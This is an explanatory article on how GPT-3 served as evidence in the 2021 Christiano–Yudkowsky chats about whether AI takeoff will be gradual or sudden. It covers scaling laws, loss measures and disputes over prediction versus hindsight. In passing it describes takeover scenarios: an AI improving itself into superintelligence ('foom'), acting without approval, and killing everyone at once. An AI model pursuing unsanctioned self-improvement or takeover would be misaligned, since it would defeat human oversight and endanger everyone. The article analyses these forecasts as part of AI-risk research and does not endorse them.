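# GPT-3 as evidence in the 2021 debates over continuous versus discontinuous AI takeoff

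## The takeoff dispute and the model it turned to

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers who expect such a period disagree about how it will unfold. On the continuous view, each AI system follows a slightly weaker one with almost as large an effect, so change is fast but has no sudden jump. On the discontinuous view, AI crosses a threshold after which its effects are far larger than those of its predecessors. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on opposite sides, debated the question in a series of written chats. No takeoff had happened, so they argued largely from the history of technology and the recent past of AI, including GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020.

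Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects what people worried about AI should do now. If it is gradual, governments and companies will have warning, and researchers can study somewhat weaker systems before the dangerous ones exist. If it is sudden, AI alignment methods (ways of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) have to be ready before anyone can test them on the systems they are meant for.

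### The two views

Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, begins with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions spread over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff, though he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

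Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on his blog, argues that somebody usually makes a slightly worse version of an invention first, because the worse version is easier to work out. Christiano adds that an AI system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. He also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half that sum, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits.

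Christiano's test is economic. He predicts a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If Christiano is right, the world would go through several years of growth far outside its experience before the first one-year doubling began.

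People usually call this "slow takeoff", which is a misleading name. The research group AI Impacts compares Christiano's criterion with the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Alexander returned to the term in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, remarking that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

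Yudkowsky does not dispute that powerful systems have forerunners, but he denies that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. One of his examples is the nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and keeps growing if it is 1.001 times. Another is Bitcoin. Nobody had launched a currency a year earlier with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its traffic.

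Yudkowsky's main example is the human species. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused ability, whereas companies building AI will select for usefulness all along. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that designs are possible in which a modest change opens up many skills at once. Alexander concluded that the analogy should not carry much weight for either side. That seems fair, since both men agree on what happened to the hominids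 and differ over whether AI development resembles it.

Yudkowsky also expects little economic warning. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, more or less at once. Part of his reason is that regulation might keep an AI that can drive safely off the roads for years, whereas a much more dangerous system would act without approval. He was therefore willing to deny Christiano's prediction outright, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the one-year doubling.

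On 21 September 2021, with help from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to identifying where they disagreed. They discussed how long an AI working alone would need to improve itself into a superintelligence, a process the participants call "foom". Both men agreed that an AI needing two years would come before an AI needing two hours. Christiano thought it would come years before, and guessed that the time needed might halve annually. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take about thirteen years, although he expected progress to speed up once AI took over the research. Yudkowsky thought the same change might take less than the two years the first AI would need to finish.

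None of this could be tested in 2021. The doubling criterion can be applied only once takeoff is under way, and Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet about growth until the world was ending. Any earlier evidence had to come from how AI had behaved so far.

### The exchanges of 2021

The chats began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section, typing objections as he read. Richard Ngo, then working on AI at OpenAI, had asked him to respond to it. Christiano joined him that evening, and they continued past midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Cotra. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, lists further conversations: one between Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman on 21 and 22 September, another with Christiano and Cotra from 22 to 24 September, and a larger group discussion that ran until 2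 October.

Most of the participants worked professionally on AI risk. The introduction to the collected logs, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists Christiano at ARC (the Alignment Research Center), Shulman at FHI (Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) and Rohin Shah at the AI company DeepMind. MIRI (2021) published the first takeoff transcript on 22 November and the last of the series at the end of February 2022, according to its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The 2021 exchanges consist of these chats and the comments on them, where readers and participants continued the argument.

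MIRI describes the logs as relatively raw and unedited. People answer a question from ten minutes earlier, take back a number, or go to bed in the middle of negotiating a bet. A remark in the logs is therefore weaker evidence of someone's considered view than a sentence in an essay would be. However, the messages have dates and times, so readers can tell when a forecast was made.

### GPT-3 and how to measure it

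GPT-3 is a neural network that continues text. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a passage, using 300 billion pieces, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave its size as 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, so GPT-3 was about 117 times as large. It was also ten times the size of any earlier model of the same general kind. OpenAI changed the design little and mostly made everything bigger. The team trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see how performance changed with size.

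The paper's title refers to what the model could do without further training. Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means training it again on thousands of examples of that job. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which means putting a few examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt might list some English phrases, each with its French translation, and end with an English phrase that has no translation. If the model has picked up the pattern, it continues with the French. GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned systems this way on some tests but did poorly on others, including a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another.

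Whether GPT-3 looks like a jump depends a good deal on what one measures, and three terms come up again and again.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and lower is better. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the word that comes next probability *p*, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "sat" a probability of one in two and "mat" one in eight, the losses on those two words are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39.

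Perplexity is *e*, the base of natural logarithms, raised to the power of the average loss. In the example, the perplexity is 4, which means that across the two words the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. GPT-2 had set the record on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection long used to compare language models, for a model with no training on that collection. Its perplexity was 35.8, and GPT-3 reduced this to 20.5. The corresponding loss fell from about 3.58 to 3.02. The same improvement is therefore a 43% drop in perplexity but a 16% drop in loss, so the choice of measure affects how large it looks.

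A downstream task is something people use or test a language model for, beyond predicting text for its own sake. One example is adding two three-digit numbers, where the answer is either right or wrong. Another is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when guessing it requires following the whole passage. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4% of the words right, compared with a previous best of 68.0%.

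Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better scores across a broad range of tasks. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is addition, so a model could go from failing at addition to doing it competently with its loss hardly changing. A scaling law, a fitted formula giving loss as a function of model size, data or computing power, is therefore not enough by itself to predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

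### What "predictable" can mean

Much of the disagreement over GPT-3 is about whether people could have predicted it, but its loss, abilities, timing and usefulness could each have been predictable or surprising, in any combination. At the start of 2020, a forecaster with a good chart of loss against model size could have read off roughly what loss a model of 175 billion parameters would reach. She could not have used the chart to predict whether that model could translate or do arithmetic from a few examples, or whether anyone would find it useful enough to buy. Nor could she have predicted from it when a company would pay for the training run, which depends on budgets and willingness to take risks.

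These possibilities are not equally relevant to takeoff. Christiano's criterion is about economic output, so usefulness is the closest match. Yudkowsky's threshold is about abilities and their effects on the world, and he readily grants that one can find some continuous part of any process by looking for it. A smooth loss curve is consistent with both views.

When a claim was made matters as much as the choice of measure. An advance prediction is a dated statement, made before an event, that the event could have proved wrong. A retrodiction explains after the event why a theory would have expected it. Both men complained about retrodiction, each with the other in mind. Christiano told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to say events proved him right has "got to be able to say something in advance". Yudkowsky said that people who trust trends look into the past and find a line that ends up where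 reality went.

The GPT-3 paper discusses one claim published before its results and another published alongside them. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling model size improved performance on LAMBADA by only 1.5%, and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3's results contradicted that conclusion, at least on LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot learning might plausibly improve with scale as loss does, and reported in the same paper that it had. They may have believed this before they trained the model, but readers can't check, because the hypothesis and the result were published together.

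Retrodiction can count against a theory that cannot accommodate GPT-3 even afterwards, but it does little to separate two theories that can. A theory of takeoff therefore earns credit from GPT-3 only for what its holders said before May 2020. The chats began nearly sixteen months later, so what the participants said in them about GPT-3 is retrodiction unless they could point to an older statement. What they said about future models could still be proved wrong.

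## What each side said about GPT-3 in 2021

GPT-3 comes up often in the 2021 exchanges, though nearly always in passing. Yudkowsky tended to list it as a surprise alongside two DeepMind systems: AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano mostly discussed it after someone else raised it. Neither man set out a full case about the model, so readers have to piece together their positions from remarks made hours or days apart.

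### Yudkowsky on 14 September

The first chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano opens with Yudkowsky alone, replying to *Takeoff speeds* for more than four hours. He mentions GPT-3 in five of his replies, not always to make the same point.

Christiano claimed that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that after any takeoff, however sudden, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that had pointed towards it, possibly including GPT-3. But he wrote that GPT-3 was not transforming society because it was below the threshold for doing so. He added later that if GPT-3 counts as one of the lesser AIs that Christiano expects to be around for some years first, then those years have already begun, "for all the good it does".

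Yudkowsky's longest comment concerns the kind of ability GPT-3 has. Christiano had argued that AI companies, unlike evolution, will select for usefulness. Yudkowsky granted that deliberate selection for generality should change things somewhat, and said that people were already attempting it with GPT-3 and with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Atari games as well as board games. He thought the result in both cases was a "weirdly shallow" generality. Neither system is as smart as a chimpanzee, yet MuZero beats chimpanzees at many Atari games and GPT-3 beats them at many problems that people can pose as text. He attributed this to gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its error. He said it memorises shallow patterns from far more data than any animal could take in, so a system covers many subjects without much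 depth in any. He also conceded that systems like GPT-3 follow a path slightly more like the gradual one Christiano describes.

In his essay, Christiano considers the idea that understanding might "click", going from very little to nearly everything. Yudkowsky replied at 20:41 that this was not his argument. He was arguing that evolution had selected a core of general ability for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that the same core turned out to be good for building spaceships. He added only at the end of the reply that one "sure could" look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and remark on how many things "seemed to simultaneously click". He named no abilities and cited no scores, so the remark is best taken as an impression that he thought others would share.

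In the last and harshest passage, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person taken in by Christiano's essay is the sort who believed Robin Hanson in 2008 and then gets "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. He listed several of Hanson's expectations that he said had been refuted, including that abilities would be domain-specific and that GPT-3's level of generality would not exist.

Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 against Hanson as evidence that a single system can pick up many abilities at once. He also thought its generality was the wrong sort because it lacked the deeper core he sees in humans, and that this explained why the model had so little effect on the world. These views are consistent with each other and with expecting a discontinuous takeoff.

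Very little of it counts against Christiano, however. His essay argues that if generality is very useful, designers will build it in as early as they can, so it will first appear in systems much weaker than a human. Yudkowsky called that part "very plausibly true". The essay does not predict narrow, specialised AI, and a broad, shallow, not very useful GPT-3 is close to what one would expect from its argument. Yudkowsky connected Christiano to the failed predictions only through readers who find both men convincing.

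The charge is weaker than it first sounds, even against Hanson. Yudkowsky noticed that Hanson had shown no surprise at GPT-3. He guessed that Hanson's readers had pictured a concrete world without such a model, while Hanson had perhaps pictured nothing that specific. If so, GPT-3 refuted the readers' picture. Yudkowsky also did not claim to have foreseen GPT-3. He said that events from 2015 to 2020 had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was, "which sure is a case of me being wrong".

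### Christiano's objection

Christiano said that, insofar as Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet about 2025. He also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that events would catch people with Christiano's views "flat-footed", arguing that to say this, Yudkowsky surely had to be making some kind of prediction himself. Yudkowsky responded by bringing up Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. They returned to Codex several times but did not agree on a bet.

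Shortly before midnight, Christiano made the objection twice more. He first said that anyone who wants to claim later developments as proof has to say beforehand what they expect. Eight minutes later, he said he could accept that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might have no observable consequences before the end, but that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for his own worldview's predictions or accuse the opposing worldview of making bad ones.

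That second half matters most for GPT-3. Someone who says an event surprised the other side is comparing two ways of forecasting. The comparison is meaningful only if the two led to different predictions about the same event, and at least one person on each side was willing to make a prediction. If Yudkowsky's view implied nothing about language models, GPT-3 could not have been a success for it. GPT-3 could still have been a failure for Christiano's view, but only if that view had implied that nothing like GPT-3 would appear, and Yudkowsky never showed that it had.

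Christiano also applied the rule to himself. Earlier that evening he had said that progress in Go would look unremarkable on a plot of playing strength against time or research spending. He called this more of a prediction than a retrodiction because he did not know the history in detail, but said he already knew enough that he "shouldn't get too much credit for it".

Christiano looked for an observation that would distinguish their views, and asked whether a graph of loss against model size would look distinctive as AI reached the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether such graphs jump when one adds the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. Christiano said not really, though he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said it would not count much against his view if the decisive technology brought no big jump on existing tasks, provided it generalised to less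 popular tasks and improved much faster there. Few-shot learning, which had been much less common than fine-tuning, fits that description fairly well, though Yudkowsky did not make the connection himself. If his view allows for a decisive technology that brings no big jump on existing tasks, a smooth loss curve cannot be evidence against it.

### Measuring the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

A week later, on 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would improve gradually at doing AI research. Christiano said that people could measure how long AI systems take to do a task and how good the results are, and that he expected steady improvement on any such measure. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measurements would capture the change in quality that lots of people said they had felt.

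Christiano asked whether they could talk about some application of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and did not name a measurement. He pointed out that the step between the two models had involved "spending 100x more". Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that does well in 99% of road situations and is economically almost worthless. Christiano said that GPT-3 was "still really dumb", and that this mattered far more than its failure to cover every case. Yudkowsky then described new cities where 99% self-driving cars would be the only cars on the road, and said the law would not let anyone build such cities. They had discussed the question about GPT-2 and GPT-3 for about two minutes, and did not come back to it that afternoon.

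Both of them therefore thought that GPT-3 had little value in 2021, but for different reasons. If the model is like a car that handles 99% of situations, most of its value depends on handling the last 1%, and a small improvement could add a great deal of value at once. If it is simply dumb, its value should rise gradually as it gets less dumb. GPT-3 alone cannot show which of them was right, but its successors could.

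The remark about money is Christiano's main explanation of why GPT-3 looked like a jump. He had said on 14 September that a fair measure of progress is how much results improve when resources are held fixed, and that research surprises him when it yields something worth far more than it cost. By that measure, a model that does much better after a hundredfold increase in spending is not especially surprising. Because OpenAI spent the money all at once, the whole improvement looks sudden to people who follow the field year by year.

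The explanation is incomplete, since it takes the hundredfold increase as given. If developers could raise spending a hundredfold just before a takeoff, the result might be as sudden as anything Yudkowsky expects. Christiano recognised this, and said on 14 September that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world's total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. In a further conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky over the next few days, he said he did not expect such jumps to last, because spending 100 times more is easy when it means a million dollars, harder when it means $100 million, and out of the question for all but the most important tasks when it means $10 billion. He therefore saw the step to GPT-3 as one that developers can take while a field is still small. This argument about budgets is reasonable, but it depends on AI already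 being a very large industry by the time takeoff begins.

Readers continued the argument about measurement in the published comments. One used a graph of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, while the writer Gwern Branwen objected that people cannot predict from such graphs which abilities will appear.

### Whether trends can be drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's objection later on 21 September, though mostly with examples other than GPT-3. He said that people can always look back and tell a story in which AlphaGo was normal and predictable, as they can about any past event. He did not remember AI researchers announcing a year beforehand that they aimed to beat the top professionals. When Christiano said that an earlier research paper had made AlphaGo quite easy to predict, Yudkowsky asked whether he was on record as having argued this at the time, just as Christiano had asked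 him for a dated statement. Christiano offered to search his old comments. Yudkowsky said that if Christiano had predicted it, that would be impressive, and would persuade him that AI was more regular than he had experienced it to be.

Yudkowsky and Christiano then tried out the problem on a real forecast and disagreed about what it had predicted. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power to estimate when machines could match a human mind. Yudkowsky remembered a date of around 2010, and Christiano remembered about 2030. When they looked up the passage during the chat, each found some support for his memory. Moravec had expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach the necessary power before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. Yudkowsky complained that later readers pick whichever date makes the forecast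 look sensible. Christiano agreed that the price of a personal computer seemed irrelevant, but thought that Moravec, read fairly, was not predicting human-level AI in 2010.

Yudkowsky concluded that "trend lines permit anything". He suggested that if AI destroyed the world, a survivor might fit a curve to the data, including the last three years, and claim that everything had gone according to trend.

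Christiano said he was "pretty unpersuaded" by this appeal to track records. In his reading of history, extrapolating trends works extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. To guard against hindsight, he offered to make predictions on any subject Yudkowsky chose, such as the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, their test scores, wages, or the size of an industry. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think he knew much about the period before the end. For the near future, he too would extrapolate trends, or ask a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Christiano found this exasperating because Yudkowsky was using a track record to criticise his method, yet if the two methods agreed about everything until the end, their records could not differ.

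Yudkowsky explained why he kept declining to bet. He expected various messy things to appear suddenly. He would then say he had not predicted them, and Christiano would say somebody could have. He could not have told anyone in 2015 that Go in particular would break above its trend, so a fair bet would have to cover a collection of trends. Christiano was willing to make such a bet if anyone could find a way to count the breaks, but they did not settle on one.

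Yudkowsky is right that a curve fitted after GPT-3 shows very little about whether anyone could have predicted it. This applies to Christiano, who did not cite a forecast of his own about language models in these September conversations. But while the point defends Yudkowsky's view against arguments from hindsight, it does not show that his view predicted anything correctly. As Christiano said that evening, Yudkowsky was also making the stronger claim. Christiano was saying that he disliked Yudkowsky's arguments, while Yudkowsky was saying that events had repeatedly surprised people like Christiano, which requires evidence.

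### The "core of generality"

The deepest disagreement about GPT-3 was over what the model lacked. It first came up the same afternoon, when Christiano guessed that the time needed for foom might halve every year. Yudkowsky took the guess literally. Thirty halvings make a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, so GPT-3 should be able to do whatever a system 30 years later could do if given a billion times as long, and he did not believe it would. Christiano agreed that it would not, because it would just keep producing one web page after another. But he distinguished being smart enough to improve itself from wanting to, and he suspected that the minimum needed for wanting to was not very hard to reach. He also noted that extra computing brings diminishing returns, which matters a good deal over a billion years.

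Yudkowsky later suggested a sign to look for before takeoff. If systems like GPT-3 stopped improving and needed any architectural innovation to get much further, rather than what he called "Stack More Layers", this would favour his view that humans differ from their ape-like ancestors in more than brain size. Christiano thought "any" was a silly standard, since OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Yudkowsky said that he would not count this, though he would count the transformer. He declined to discuss specific ideas because he did not want anyone to carry them out.

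At 17:39 Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality", and that he expected the technology to "gracefully glide up" to human-level intelligence capable of improving itself. He said that GPT-3 clearly did not really understand what was going on, but that this would change well before the end, after which a model would seem like a rather dumb person. He expected that GPT-5, which did not yet exist, would be able to improve itself into a superintelligence if asked, though this would take a long time. Yudkowsky also expected the lack of understanding to go away before the end, but he thought this would take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought it would be enough to add layers and perhaps change the training loss.

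The two men then tried to establish what would count as big. Christiano proposed five changes, and Yudkowsky classified them.

- Letting the model look things up in a much longer stretch of text was borderline. Three times the length would be nothing much, but 100 times would change the game.
- Layers that solve optimisation problems internally were a big change.
- Reusing a model's internal activity from one stretch of text in the next, and sharing parameters across layers, was not a large change relative to an existing design that already did something similar.
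- Having the model take random internal actions and learn from the results sounded large.
- "Mixture of experts", in which only some parts of a network work on any given input, was one he was tempted to call small, because he thought it did the same thing as before.

Christiano pointed out that, by these standards, researchers were making big changes more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to find a big change to try but much harder to find one that works. Christiano then proposed the test that he said felt the most fundamental: whether important future models would lie on the existing scaling laws, with new ideas equivalent to perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing, or would be radically better than those laws implied.

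Yudkowsky did not commit to a number. He said that he would not have expected much of the transformer if someone had described it to him before anyone had tried it, and that the next weird trick might surprise him in the same way. He expected that for GPT-5 to "start-to-awaken", it would need a change that let it do something different, and that this change would be a bigger departure than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

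In that last comparison, Yudkowsky treated all three GPT models as lacking the core he thinks makes humans different, so whatever he earlier said had clicked in GPT-3 was something else. His evidence for this core comes from human evolution. Christiano's view also allows for a GPT-3 that is broad and dumb, so the model as it stood in 2021 fitted both accounts. They disagreed about whether further development along the same lines would fix the dumbness.

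### Concessions in the later conversations

Others took part when the conversation continued over the following days. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that people could learn much about AI from the history of bridges and ships, compared with looking at how smart GPT-3 was in the ways that matter. He disagreed that GPT-3 was doing basically what human brains do on a smaller scale, but he could understand someone concluding that from its behaviour. Cotra suggested betting on how coherent people would find the output of language models, for instance whether GPT-4 would seem more coherent to them than GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He expected scores on published tests to stay on trend, partly because researchers aim for them. He thought people's own sense of a model's intelligence would be harder to fool but much harder to bet on.

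Yudkowsky also softened his original charge. Christiano explained that he had been offering bets on anything at all largely because he was frustrated at hearing that reality surprises people like him. He said that if Yudkowsky wanted to call this way of reasoning empirically worthless, he ought to be able to name some future case in which it would fail. Yudkowsky said he had been trying to revise the claim. When he tried to reason this way himself, the method seemed to fit the past badly, and he did not understand why it implied one thing and not another. This is a much weaker claim than the one about being caught flatfooted, since Yudkowsky was describing his own difficulty with the method and left open how well Christiano might do with it.

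Christiano had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had done so when it was new. Based on the original paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated the gain at about 100 times for English-to-German translation and 10 times for English-to-French. Christiano had not expected figures that large. He said they were evidence against his view, though there were many other data points, and he did not expect more wins of that size as the field grew. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers, so Christiano could explain the step between them by increased spending, but he admitted that the design they shared had been a bigger jump than he would have expected on his view.

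Later in the same discussion, Yudkowsky said it would be mild evidence for Christiano's view if the next few years were full of announcements that somebody had spent 100 times more on computing and got much better results. He called this business as usual and "perfectly on track for the Paulverse", his name for the world as Christiano sees it. GPT-3 had been an announcement of this kind. Such results were also possible under Yudkowsky's own view, but he accepted that they must be at least slightly less probable under it.

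Yudkowsky said something similar about GPT-3 itself in a later conversation with Ngo, who asked how far GPT-3's shallow pattern-learning was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", which seemed to him close to Christiano's. His reason was that Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. This did not convince him that simply scaling the design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, would produce human-level performance. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions himself, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. "Not especially that come to mind", he answered, adding that his model of the future did not really equip him to know such things.

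This is the most important exchange in the logs about who can claim credit for predicting GPT-3. Yudkowsky credited Amodei, who had apparently made the prediction beforehand. Christiano had been urging Yudkowsky to give credit on that basis, and by that rule Yudkowsky could claim none for himself. Christiano does not automatically get the credit either, because the prediction was Amodei's. Ngo did recall Christiano being optimistic about language when he visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, but he was recalling this three years later and did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had got by that summer.

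In another of his later chats with Christiano, Yudkowsky continued to post evidence for both sides. He called one item "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He also posted a report that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, which he said would falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI if true. He was still having trouble finding out how many frames MuZero would have needed.

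The rest of the discussion with Ngo shows what Yudkowsky meant by "shallow". Ngo compared GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence and suggested that the model might do better at abstract scientific talk. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was better read and had a real advantage in breadth, but that this was worth little without the person's depth. He thought many such people, if paid enough, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers, which GPT-3 could not do, and to write better nonsense than GPT-3 about a narrow area of science.

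To test this, Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said a fair comparison would have the person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit, write new ones, and hear from someone whether they sounded real. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said it could do so by paraphrasing points from the internet, without being able to do science. He said an AI writing papers that reviewers liked would not settle the matter either, since he thought reviewers already passed a lot of empty work. Ngo said this position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which their predictions differed.

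## Whether GPT-3 followed existing trend lines

People in the 2021 exchanges who discussed whether GPT-3 was on trend often had different trends in mind. Some meant a model's loss plotted against the computing power used to train it, while others meant the best result so far plotted against the date. A model can do exactly as well as its computing power implies and still be years ahead of the trend over time, if its makers spend far more than anyone has before. Christiano was appealing to the trend in computing power when he said that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had meant spending 100 times more. People who remember GPT-3 as a shock are usually thinking of the trend over time.

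### Loss against computing power

Researchers had drawn lines of this sort before GPT-3. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how the error of neural networks falls as they get more training data. They tested machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found a power law in all four. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the error by a fixed factor, so the results lie on a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The team could measure the slope of each line, but no theory explained it.

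*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 came out, reported a much more detailed study of transformers. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and several also worked on GPT-3. They trained models ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power, as long as the others were not in short supply. The design of the network mattered far less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

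Kaplan and colleagues also found that ten times the computing power is best used to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. The Baidu team had found the opposite, that the need for data grows faster than the model. Brown and colleagues followed Kaplan and colleagues' finding when they built GPT-3, and trained much larger models on much less text than was usual.

For a model of the best size for its budget, the formula is

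L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that carries out 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Because the exponent is so small, improvement is expensive. Doubling the computing power takes about 3% off the loss, and multiplying it by 100 takes off about 21%.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that the model reads and predicts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Dividing 3.1 × 10^8 by 3,640 gives about 85,000, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives a loss of 1.76. In January 2020, an outsider who knew how large a training run OpenAI was planning could have forecast that loss.

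Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's loss but did not print the number. They reported "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law" after extending the trend by two more orders of magnitude. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) later printed the formula refitted to the GPT-3 models, which gives a loss of 1.73 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

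| Formula | Constant (petaflop/s-days) | Exponent | Loss at 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020, efficient training | 3.1 × 10^8 | 0.050 | 1.76 |
| January 2020, fixed batch size | 1.6 × 10^7 | 0.057 | 1.61 |
| Refit including the GPT-3 models | 3.47 × 10^8 | 0.048 | 1.73 |

The 1.61 comes from a cruder formula in the January paper, fitted to training runs that all processed the same amount of text between parameter updates. GPT-3 did somewhat worse than this formula predicted. However, Kaplan and colleagues had already recommended the efficient-training formula for predictions, so it was not chosen afterwards because it matched. The paper also prescribes a correction for the amount of text processed between updates, which raises the forecast for GPT-3 from 1.76 to 1.78.

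The 1.73 figure comes from a curve that OpenAI fitted to data that included GPT-3, so it must be close to GPT-3's loss but is not an exact measurement of it. Because the fit included GPT-3, only the January formula counts as an advance prediction.

The two teams also measured loss on different text, which complicates the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues trained and tested on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Only 22% of GPT-3's training examples came from a version of that collection, while 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 could also process 2,048 tokens at once, compared with 1,024 in the earlier study, and more preceding text makes the next token easier to predict.

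A model's loss can vary a great deal with the text it is tested on. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, reports GPT-3's loss on several collections of text in bits per byte (roughly, per character). GPT-3 scored 0.62 on web pages, 0.80 on books, 0.95 on technical chat logs and 1.37 on mathematics problems. The difference in text partly explains why GPT-3's loss on the Penn Treebank, 3.02, was so much higher than 1.73. Another reason is that researchers normally measure loss on the Penn Treebank per word, and a word is often more than one token.

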